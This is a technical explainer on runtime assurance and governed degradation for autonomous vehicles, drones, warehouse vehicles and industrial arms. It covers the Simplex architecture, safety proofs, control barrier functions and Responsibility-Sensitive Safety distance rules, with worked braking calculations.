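# Runtime assurance and governed degradation for autonomous vehicles, drones and industrial robots

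## What runtime assurance is and why a safe stop differs by machine

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping an autonomous machine safe while it works. A simple, well-verified safeguard monitors the machine and overrides its more capable but less predictable software before the machine breaks a stated safety property, such as keeping clear of people. Governed degradation is a companion method for reducing the machine's capability after a fault or a loss of confidence. The machine loses capability in steps its designers fixed beforehand, and each step down or back up has a named authority. Engineers apply both methods to self-driving vehicles, drones, warehouse vehicles and industrial robots.

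*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards body ASTM wrote with drones in mind, names the parts of a runtime assurance system. The complex function is the capable part that nobody has verified to the usual aviation standards, such as a learned planner. The monitor checks during operation whether the machine is still within its limits. The recovery function, or backup controller, is simpler and better verified, and it takes control when the monitor triggers.

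### One intervention from start to finish

A warehouse vehicle is moving down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. Its planner has the instruction to fetch a pallet, and it proposes to hold that speed on a path that leads towards a worker half hidden behind stacked goods. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives figures for a vehicle in this position (Or heads a company, STATE16, and the paper is a literature review). Before the command reaches the wheels, the monitor computes how much room the vehicle needs to stop:

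d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the three terms are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 metres, so the vehicle needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. The goods block part of the view, so the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres. The command therefore fails the check, whatever confidence value the planner assigns to it.

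The recovery function now takes over, and in this vehicle it only brakes. By the same formula, the vehicle stops after one second and 0.75 metres, with five centimetres to spare. The late sighting of the worker used up most of the margin. ASTM treats crossing the trigger threshold (0.95 metres here) as an expected event that starts a recovery, whereas crossing the outer bound, here contact with the worker, means that the runtime assurance system has failed.

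The monitor therefore has to trigger while braking can still work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the recovery function can still keep the machine safe, and the override must come before the machine leaves it.

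A full stop is only one possible response. The check can have five outcomes, according to Or: authorize the command, modify it, block it, substitute a fallback, or escalate to a person. If the vehicle had been starting from rest, capping its speed at 1.0 m/s would have been enough, because at that speed it needs only 0.76 metres to stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for road vehicles, between filters that adjust a command so that the task continues and fail-safe supervision that ends the task.

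Once the worker has walked on, the vehicle can resume in a degraded mode, for example at lower speed until it has a clear view again. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell in a working factory that had two levels of response. The robot stopped fully if anything entered its active workspace, and slowed to 70% of normal speed if something entered only the surrounding strip, which reached 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. A neural network detected these intrusions, so the safeguard was itself a learned component, and the paper presents it as a research prototype without safety certification.

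Suppose instead that the goods have fallen and the aisle stays blocked. The vehicle has no behaviour for this and calls an operator, who may approve a detour, steer the vehicle out remotely or send someone to clear the floor. Control then has to return to the planner, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two designs for this. An unlatched system goes back to normal control as soon as the machine is in a safe state again, while a latched system stays with the backup until a specified release condition holds. If a worker is beside the vehicle, an unlatched system may start moving it the moment the worker steps aside, whereas a latched system can wait until someone presses a reset button. ASTM adds that designers should prevent "chattering", the rapid switching between planner and backup.

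### Why designers add a runtime layer

The traditional way to make a machine safe is design-time assurance. Engineers work out what would happen if each component failed, set a standard of rigour to match, and show that the component meets it before the machine enters service. In commercial aviation, the limit for the worst failures is a probability of 10⁻⁹, which Hobbs and colleagues put at about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers cannot demonstrate that rate through test flights, because one aircraft flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

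Engineers verify conventional software by writing requirements, tracing the code to them and examining the code. A neural network with millions of learned parameters has little that can be traced to requirements, and its possible inputs, such as camera images or laser scans, are far too numerous to test one by one. Hobbs and colleagues note some progress in proving properties of such networks, but find that their complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees. ASTM's list of functions that call for a runtime layer extends beyond machine learning to commercial parts whose source code the buyer cannot inspect and car components with a long service record but no aviation paperwork.

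Runtime assurance leaves a complex function, such as a planner, unverified and uses a safeguard to limit what it can do. The safeguard only has to determine correctly whether the vehicle can still stop, which is a much smaller problem than finding the best way to a pallet. Checking the safeguard gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat the check when they retrain the planner. This is a large part of the appeal for companies that update their software every few weeks.

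The complex function can also be a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which Hobbs and colleagues count as runtime assurance, rolled the wings level and pulled up. ASTM also allows a person to serve as either the complex function or the recovery function.

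Design-time assurance does not disappear from such a machine. It moves to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which engineers must still verify in the old way. ASTM warns designers against using the runtime layer to make up for a badly designed complex function. It also has them calculate where the protection applies. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of situations in which each monitor reliably detects trouble, and R₁, R₂ and so on those in which each recovery function reliably works, then the coverage is

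(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

A problem is covered only if a monitor can detect it and a recovery function can handle it. A vehicle whose makers verified its brakes only on dry concrete has no coverage for an oil spill, even if its sensors detect the oil.

Runtime assurance also depends on timing. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), a NASA paper on drones, treats the untrusted controller as a black box. Its safety argument assumes that the backup is trustworthy and that the monitor samples often enough to leave the backup time to act. If a monitor checks the warehouse vehicle ten times a second, the vehicle travels 12 centimetres between checks.

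Independence may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. The warehouse check can fail, as Or describes, when an out-of-date map shows the aisle as clear. The planner proposes a shortcut through it, and the low-level controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. No component reports a fault, and the vehicle drives on. This is a common-cause failure, in which one error disables both the complex function and its safeguard. Separate sensors help. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes a Volvo truck plant where six robots carry mufflers 150 metres to the assembly line among pedestrians and manually operated vehicles. Ceiling cameras and a central computer cluster locate the robots and plan their paths, but each robot also has its own short-range radar and bumper stop, which can trigger emergency braking even if the central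 map is wrong.

### Operating limits, fallback and the people involved

Most of the remaining terms come from road vehicles. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as place, weather, time of day, and type of road or site. When a serious fault occurs or the vehicle reaches the edge of that domain, a person or the system itself must carry out a fallback. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, so a system that can drive unaided on a motorway may still need a human when something breaks.

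A fallback aims for a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines this as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The British standards body BSI's entry *Minimal risk condition* lists typical reasons for ending a trip this way, including mechanical breakdown and a human driver who ignores a request to take over. The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". Neither definition guarantees safety. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE pointed out, in *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), that the UN text did not require a report when a vehicle reached this condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place.

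A degraded mode keeps the machine working but reduces its speed, operating area, tasks or autonomy. For example, the nuclear-site inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) continues its patrol more slowly in Caution mode. In Emergency Retrieval mode, it stops where it is until people recover it.

In governed degradation, written rules set in advance what triggers each step, who has authority over it, and what must be true before the machine steps back up. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on cars that park themselves, comes close to this. Recognised damage or misuse sends the car straight to the minimal risk condition, but the trip may continue if a brief positioning error only makes the car seem to have left its permitted area. To leave the minimal risk condition, the car may be switched to manual mode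 and driven away by a driver. The operating manual must define every role that safe operation requires and designate the people responsible. Without such rules, a machine may still slow down sensibly, but nobody can check afterwards whether it should have or who allowed it to speed up again.

A person can help an automated vehicle from a distance either through remote assistance, by advising the system or answering a question while it continues driving, or through remote driving, by steering and braking. *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, from AutoVision News, traces the distinction to SAE's definitions. The EU's 2022 regulation permits only remote assistance. Its "remote intervention operator" may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes or, after an emergency stop, ask the vehicle to move to a better spot at no more than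 6 km/h.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the UN body that handles vehicle rules (UNECE), would require manufacturers to produce a safety case for automated driving.

### Safe states of four machines

Standing still was safe for the warehouse vehicle, but it is not always safe for other machines. The design of the whole layer depends on whether it is. The times in the table are rough illustrations.

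| Machine | What can hurt whom | Safe state | Time to reach it | Who can be called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Collision with passengers, other drivers, cyclists or pedestrians | Parked out of traffic; a stop in the lane only as a last resort | About 5 seconds to stop from motorway speed, often far longer to leave the road | Remote assistant, on-board operator, roadside crew |
| Drone | Falling craft or spinning rotors hitting people below; collision with other aircraft | On the ground, clear of people; hovering or circling only buys time | About half a minute to descend 100 metres at 3 m/s, plus any flight to a landing site | Remote pilot |
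| Warehouse vehicle | Vehicle or load striking or crushing a worker | Stopped, with the load stable and the aisle passable | About 1 second at walking pace | Floor staff, fleet supervisor |
| Industrial arm | Arm, tool or workpiece striking or trapping a nearby worker | Halted, with brakes holding the arm | Often about a second or less, more with a heavy load at speed | Line worker, maintenance technician |

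A halted robot arm is usually safe because it stands on a fixed base and no traffic approaches it. The main exception is when a person is trapped against a surface, because freezing the arm does not free them. By contrast, a car on a fast road that brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) stops in 5 seconds and 75 metres, but it is then stationary in a lane where the next driver may arrive at 108 km/h. Its fallback may therefore have to keep steering and sensing for some time after the fault that triggered it, which requires spare hardware as well as simple software.

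A safe stop also differs between types of drone. Hobbs and colleagues note that drones that can take off vertically can come to rest in a safe location, while fixed-wing aircraft need something like a safe circle to fly. A hovering drone can stay at rest only while its battery lasts. If a multirotor loses all power at 100 metres, it reaches the ground in roughly five seconds, and software cannot stop the fall. Its recovery function must therefore begin while it still has enough energy to land.

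These differences also determine how much harm a nuisance trigger does, meaning an intervention when there was no real danger. Some warehouse robots halt or retreat whenever a person comes near. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) criticises this approach because it ignores whether the person has noticed the robot. A needless stop in a warehouse mostly wastes time, but a needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause the crash that the monitor is meant to prevent, so a designer cannot just choose the most cautious threshold.

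### What different evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can show that a backup controller keeps a modelled machine safe under stated assumptions, but not that the real machine matches the model. Worst-case calculations, like the one for the aisle, turn assumptions about delay and braking into a distance or a speed limit. Design analysis can show whether a single fault leads to the intended degraded mode or also disables the safeguard. Engineers have to test a monitor in simulation and in service to learn how often it triggers in time and how often it triggers unnecessarily.

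When a person is the fallback, only experiments on operators can measure how quickly and how well people respond. Data from deployed fleets can show how often events happen in real use, including events nobody thought to test, if companies count them consistently. Incident investigations explain how a particular series of safeguards failed, but a handful of cases are too few to show how often such failures happen.

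The evidence is also uneven across hazards. Zheng and colleagues reviewed research on road vehicles and found that methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while protection against semantic errors and situations unlike the training data relies heavily on empirical validation. A stopping distance can be formally guaranteed, but the braking formula is only as reliable as the clearance it receives from a perception network, which may make a semantic error such as classifying a crouching worker as a stack of boxes.

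## Proofs that a monitor and a backup controller keep a system safe

### The Simplex architecture

Most safety proofs for runtime assurance concern the Simplex architecture, in which a switch gives control to either the complex function or a verified recovery function. Simplex began as a way for engineers to install new control software while a factory kept running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, one of the four authors, generalized the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Simplex is still the standard starting point. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026),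 in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that contain large language or vision models.

Besides the complex function, the monitor and the recovery function, ASTM's standard F3269 includes an input manager and a switch. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe them in *ASTM F3269*, a paper written while ASTM's members were still voting on the standard's second edition. The input manager first validates incoming data and checks it for consistency, because the other safety parts may not use unassured data directly. The monitor may check the behaviour of the whole machine or the output of the complex function, and the switch activates the recovery function that the monitor selects. There may be several monitors and several recovery functions, but the switch must always receive one unambiguous instruction.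 When the paper was written, the working group was still discussing whether the complex function's commands should also go through the input manager before reaching the monitor, since a corrupted command could otherwise disturb the monitor.

The monitor, the switch and the recovery function each need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed on its own. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, all three must meet the most demanding level. They can still be very simple. In a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center, the monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses a geofence, a boundary on the map, so that it does not fly on over a populated area.

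### The safety theorem

Let S be the set of safe states and R the recoverable set, which lies inside S. Write x for the state of the machine at one check, u for the command it executes until the next check, and w for any disturbance in between, such as a gust or a slipping wheel. The next state is f(x, u, w). The theorem needs two conditions:

1. If x is in R, the recovery function's command keeps the machine in R until the next check, for every disturbance w that the designer has allowed for.
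2. The monitor passes a command u from the complex function only if that command also keeps the machine in R for every such w. Otherwise the switch hands control to the recovery function.

If the machine starts in R, it stays in R, and therefore in S, for as long as it runs. The proof is by induction on the checks. Suppose the machine is in R at one check, as it is at the start. If the monitor passes the complex function's command, the machine is still in R at the next check by condition 2. If the recovery function acts instead, the same holds by condition 1. The proof does not depend on how the complex function chose its command.

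For example, a vehicle moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and has a total delay of 0.2 seconds between one decision and the next chance to brake. It covers 0.4 metres during the delay and 2²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.33 metres while braking, so it needs 1.73 metres to stop. If it is 2.0 metres from a stack of goods and the planner commands it to hold its speed, it will have 1.6 metres left after 0.2 seconds and need 1.33 to brake, so the monitor passes the command. If the planner instead commanded it to accelerate at 1 m/s², it would have 1.58 metres left and need 1.61, so the monitor would reject the command. After the vehicle has held its speed, it is 1.6 metres from the goods at the next check. Holding speed again would leave only 1.2 metres, less than the 1.33 it needs, so the recovery function brakes and the vehicle stops 27 centimetres short of the goods.

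With a slower monitor, the vehicle must brake earlier or drive more slowly. If the total delay is 0.5 seconds, the threshold rises from 1.73 to 2.33 metres at the same speed, or the vehicle can keep the old threshold by slowing to about 1.65 m/s. If the designer changes neither, the guarantee no longer holds. A vehicle 1.8 metres from the goods passes the check, travels a metre before the next one, and hits them at about 1.3 m/s.

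*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) states similar conditions for a road vehicle. It requires that the check never passes an action that breaks the safety constraints, that the vehicle starts in a set of manoeuvrable states, and that from every state in that set the safety layer has an action that keeps the vehicle in it. Under these conditions, the theorem shows that each action the system chooses satisfies the constraints. The guarantee extends to a whole journey only if the constraints also require the next state to be manoeuvrable, because an action can avoid a collision now and still leave no room to brake.

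For a vehicle on a straight line, the recoverable set follows from the braking formula, but for most machines it is much harder to find. The original Simplex design used an ellipse, as *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) notes. The engineer looks for an energy-like function V(x) that always falls while the backup controller is in charge, as a marble's energy falls when it rolls to rest in a bowl. If V starts at or below some value c, it never rises above c, so the backup controller keeps the machine within the set of states where V(x) ≤ c. Engineers can compute such an ellipse directly for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, the ellipse often covers only part of the true recoverable set, and the machine then switches to its backup sooner than it has to.

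### Computing where the machine could go

Reachability analysis gives a closer fit. It computes all the states the machine could reach, given everything uncertain about it, rather than one predicted path. Suppose the vehicle's speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s and its braking is between 1.3 and 1.7 m/s². With the 0.2-second delay, it could stop anywhere from 1.44 to 2.12 metres ahead, and it is safe only if that whole stretch is clear.

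The reachable set of a real machine is usually curved, so software has to enclose it in a simpler shape such as a box. The box includes states the machine cannot reach, and because each step of the computation starts from the whole previous box, the excess grows. This growth, called the wrapping effect, makes a monitor trigger too early. Tighter shapes reduce it but take longer to compute, and a small onboard processor may not finish within one control period.

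In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute recoverable sets at design time for a wheeled robot of the kind that might deliver parcels. They do this separately for different parts of the parameter range, and the robot assembles the set for its current situation as it drives. The robot can also choose between several verified backup controllers. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A proof has to use the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average but still under a tenth of the control period.

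### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

The backup controller may be too complicated to verify in advance, for instance if it has to steer round obstacles to reach the hard shoulder. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify it. At every step the complex function proposes one command, and the backup controller produces a plan starting with that command and meant to bring the machine to safety. A decision module then simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, meaning that the machine stays safe throughout it and for ever after, the module stores it and executes its first command. Otherwise, the module discards the plan and continues with the one it stored earlier.

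In the example, the plan at 2.0 metres is to hold speed for 0.2 seconds and then brake to a standstill. This takes 1.73 metres, so the module accepts the plan. At 1.6 metres, the module rejects a new plan of the same kind, and the vehicle brakes immediately, as the rest of the old plan requires. The induction is the same as before, except that each step relies on a stored plan, whereas classical Simplex relies on a verified controller. The decision module replaces a permanently safe plan only with another one, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty or the new check takes too long.

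A decision module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, and the machine would never leave its starting position. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency. The complex function keeps control throughout if every command it issues is recoverable, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real controllers meet these conditions only approximately, so designers still have to measure how often the decision module intervenes.

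The runtime check relies on an accurate model of the machine. For seven simulated robots with uncertain positions or motion, computing the reachable sets took about two milliseconds on a laptop. In another demonstration, 15 simulated F-16s guided by neural networks cross a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. Without the check, the same networks lead to a collision. The check simulates the aircraft without accounting for uncertainty, so the proof covers only the modelled aircraft in still air. Speed may also be a limit. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated all 15 in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions.

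### Correcting a command with a control barrier function

Simplex leaves a command alone until the last recoverable moment and then replaces it. A control barrier function instead corrects the command a little at a time. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind. The designer writes the safety margin as a function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and requires every command to satisfy

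dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. With α = 1 per second, it can lose at most 63% of its value in a second. It therefore never passes below zero, and the machine stays in the safe set.

For the braking vehicle, a natural margin is the clear distance d minus the braking distance, with b for the maximum braking:

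h = d − v²/(2b)

As the vehicle drives towards a stationary obstacle, d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a, the commanded acceleration. So dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With v = 2, b = 1.5 and α = 1, the margin h at 4 metres is 2.67 metres, and the vehicle may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². At 2 metres the margin is 0.67 metres, and the vehicle must brake at 1.0 m/s² or more. The acceleration limit falls to zero at 3.33 metres, so it doesn't affect a planner holding a constant speed until the vehicle reaches that distance. When h reaches zero, the vehicle must brake fully.

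The barrier function starts to slow the vehicle at almost twice the distance at which Simplex would switch, but does so more gently. A larger α brings that starting distance closer to Simplex's switching distance. With α = 3, the vehicle may hold its speed until it is 2 metres away. The formula leaves out the 0.2-second delay, so a real design would need an extra margin.

When the machine can steer as well as brake, software solves a small optimization problem in each control period to find the permitted command closest to the planner's. Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses of this approach. The problem may have no solution if the brakes or steering cannot meet the condition, and then the guarantee fails. Near the edge of the safe set, the constraint can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators. Engineers also have no general method for constructing a valid h for a nonlinear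 machine with limited actuators.

Disturbances weaken the result further. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbance the machine stays only within an enlarged version of the safe set. If the vehicle can accelerate 0.3 m/s² more than commanded, the margin h can fall to −0.4 metres at speeds up to 2 m/s, so the designer has to add 0.4 metres of clearance.

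An intermediate option is to blend the commands of the planner and the backup, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues point out that the two commands can cancel out. If the planner steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, the averaged command can send the vehicle straight into the pillar.

### A machine-checked proof for drones

A proof on paper can hide a gap. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* therefore puts the Simplex argument into PVS, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every logical step. The model includes both the discrete decisions of the monitor and the continuous motion of the drone. NASA's researchers proved a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three obligations. Here S is the safety property, M the condition under which the complex function may keep control,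 and G a handover condition that the designer chooses:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is either M or G.
2. If the complex function starts from a safe state and the monitor checks M at least every τ seconds, S stays true, and whenever M fails, G is true.
3. Starting from any state where G is true, the recovery function can run for any length of time and S stays true.

If a designer proves these three statements for a particular drone, the general rule implies that the combined system is safe. If the drone may return to its complex function, the designer must also prove that M is true whenever the recovery function gives up control. NASA also offers a rule for proving that some run of the recovery function makes M true again, which is weaker than proving that every run does.

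The paper applies the rules to three cases. In one, a delivery drone flies between buildings and another aircraft approaches head-on. The recovery function moves the drone sideways until the other has passed. For a required separation D, a top speed V and a sideways acceleration A, the drone must start to move while the gap is still larger than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 20 metres, V = 15 m/s, A = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, that distance is about 169 metres. Checking only once a second would add another 15 metres. The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight and does not turn towards the drone as the drone moves aside.

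Another case is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular area. A warning ring must surround the region where the complex function may fly the drone. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus the diameter of a full turn. At 20 m/s, with half a second between checks and a turning radius of 100 metres, that is 210 metres. The model is two-dimensional and does not include wind.

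In the third case, a drone follows another and has to keep its distance. Work on the proof showed that the designers had to add an upper limit on τ. However, the switching distance printed in the paper seems to be wrong. For a closing speed of 6 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² and a check every 0.5 seconds, the formula gives 5.6 metres on top of the required spacing. The follower needs 9, because it gains 3 metres on the leader before it brakes and 6 more while braking. The printed distance also shrinks as checks become less frequent, when it should grow. This may be a transcription error that is absent from the machine-checked files, but the proof would not cover a drone that used the printed formula.

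### Checking that the mission can still succeed

These examples all protect distance or airspace, but a vehicle can satisfy such a property and still skip a stop or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks both safety and mission feasibility. The monitor simulates each high-level command several steps ahead and rejects it if a predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission infeasible. The checks cover missed checkpoints, restricted areas and the remaining fuel budget.

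In one experiment, researchers injected faulty mission commands into a driving simulator, with 108 runs for each method. Without any monitor, the mission succeeded in about 44% of runs. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults and left the success rate unchanged. The researchers' own monitor raised it to 73%. A monitor that checked the mission rules without looking ahead detected faults in 41% of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44%, often because the vehicle could no longer recover by the time the fault was detected.

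The result is experimental and has no theorem like the one for Simplex behind it. The fallback slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane, but nothing guarantees that the mission remains feasible meanwhile, so condition 1 fails and the induction cannot start. A proof would need a recovery function that preserves the fuel and the route as well as the clear distance.

### The premises and where they fail first

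Proofs of this type share five premises.

The proofs require accurate data on the machine's state, including the position of anything it might hit. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails. Their safety layer uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee therefore covers low obstacles only at short range, which limits how fast the vehicle can travel and still be certain to stop in time.

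The proofs hold only if disturbances, including the behaviour of other people, stay within a known bound. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles are stationary, but argue that their guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, and therefore on motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. However, a car that cuts in immediately shortens the gap. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

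The actuators must work as modelled. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change the machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a more robust version. A slippery floor has a similar effect even when nothing has failed. If the example vehicle can brake at only 1.0 m/s², it needs 2.4 metres to stop instead of 1.73, and it still hits the goods at about 1.2 m/s even if the intervention is correct and on time.

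The delay must have an upper bound that accounts for the processor's slowest possible computation. A safe state must also exist, and the machine must start in a state from which it can reach one. Mehmood and colleagues treat circling forever as safe for their F-16s, which is true only in a model where fuel never runs out.

The premise that fails first depends on the machine. The ranking in this table is an engineering judgement based on how each machine works, and nobody has measured it.

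| Machine | Likely to fail first | Likely to fail next |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | True state: it must detect every relevant object at long range and high speed | Bounded disturbance: other drivers cut in or cross |
| Drone | Bounded disturbance: a gust can exceed the modelled wind, and a small craft has little thrust in reserve | Existing safe state: the battery runs down or the landing site is occupied |
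| Warehouse vehicle | True state: racks and pallets hide people until they are close | Working actuators: a heavy load or wet floor lengthens braking |
| Industrial arm | Working actuators: a heavier tool or workpiece lengthens the stop | Bounded disturbance: a hand moves faster than the designer assumed |

A common-cause failure can also make several of a proof's premises false at once. The safety case therefore has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory, as *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out.

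Some sharing can be worthwhile because a monitor with less information brakes more often. Bansal and colleagues let their monitor use the lane markings found by the vehicle's neural network, so that it doesn't have to brake for an obstacle in the next lane. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee, which covers a failure of obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails too, the monitor is less useful than one that doesn't use the lane data. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to the next component, the chance of a system failure is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with an isolated one and 62.5% with one that uses the lane data.

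The proof requires that the monitor use nothing that feeds into the obstacle detector, since an error in a shared input could make both wrong. Lane detection counts as independent because neither detector uses the other's output. However, both detectors use the same cameras and laser scanner, so a dirty lens could disable them together.

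## Safe-distance rules for cars, robots and drones

Companies, regulators and standards bodies have turned assumptions about braking, delay and other people's behaviour into minimum-distance rules, which in effect mark the edge of the recoverable set. The rules for cars, robot arms and drones come from separate traditions, but all three calculate the minimum distance by adding the same components.

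| Part of the distance | Car following another car | Robot arm near a worker | Drone near the edge of its flight area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting | Car's travel before it brakes | Travel of arm and worker before the arm brakes | Drone's travel before it brakes |
| Stopping | Car's braking distance, minus the leader's | Arm's stopping distance, plus the worker's travel meanwhile | Drone's braking distance |
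| Margin for error | No separate term; cautious values for the other terms | Worker's reach and errors in both positions | Errors in satellite position, steering and map |

### Cars: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules for cars are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the legal duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable care but need not prepare for everything others could do. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway, for example, cannot prevent another car from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. Its rules cover following, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and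 evasive action.

The rule for following another car has the simplest formula. In the worst case, the car in front brakes hard without warning while the car behind is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

- v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time.
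- b is the braking that the rear car can be sure to achieve.
- B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because that car also moves forward while it brakes. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

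Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 55.1 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, gives a minimum gap of 40.4 metres. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 metres and the minimum gap to 22.0 metres.

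RSS also defines what the car must do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or more, or stay stopped if it is already stationary, until the gap is safe again. Like the Simplex proof, the proof that the car never hits the one in front uses induction. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

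The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation small. For two cars approaching head-on, the safe distance is the sum of both cars' response and braking distances. With the values above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that is 131 metres.

### What IEEE 2846 adds

The values in the formula are assumptions about how people drive. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering society IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions that a car's safety model must make about other road users. Each one is a limit on a quantity such as speed, braking or change of heading. For a car following another, the only relevant limit is how hard the car in front may brake. A pedestrian crossing the road also requires limits on speed, acceleration and turning. An assumption counts as reasonably foreseeable if the behaviour is technically possible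 and occurs at a credible or measurable rate.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to measure such limits. They used almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, no lead vehicle braked harder than about 2.0 m/s².

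That figure would be a dangerous choice for B, because three hours of campus traffic may not include an emergency stop. With B at 2 and b at 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of zero at 20 m/s. This result is wrong, because the proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. A direct calculation gives a gap of about 1.5 metres. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it almost immediately after starting to brake.

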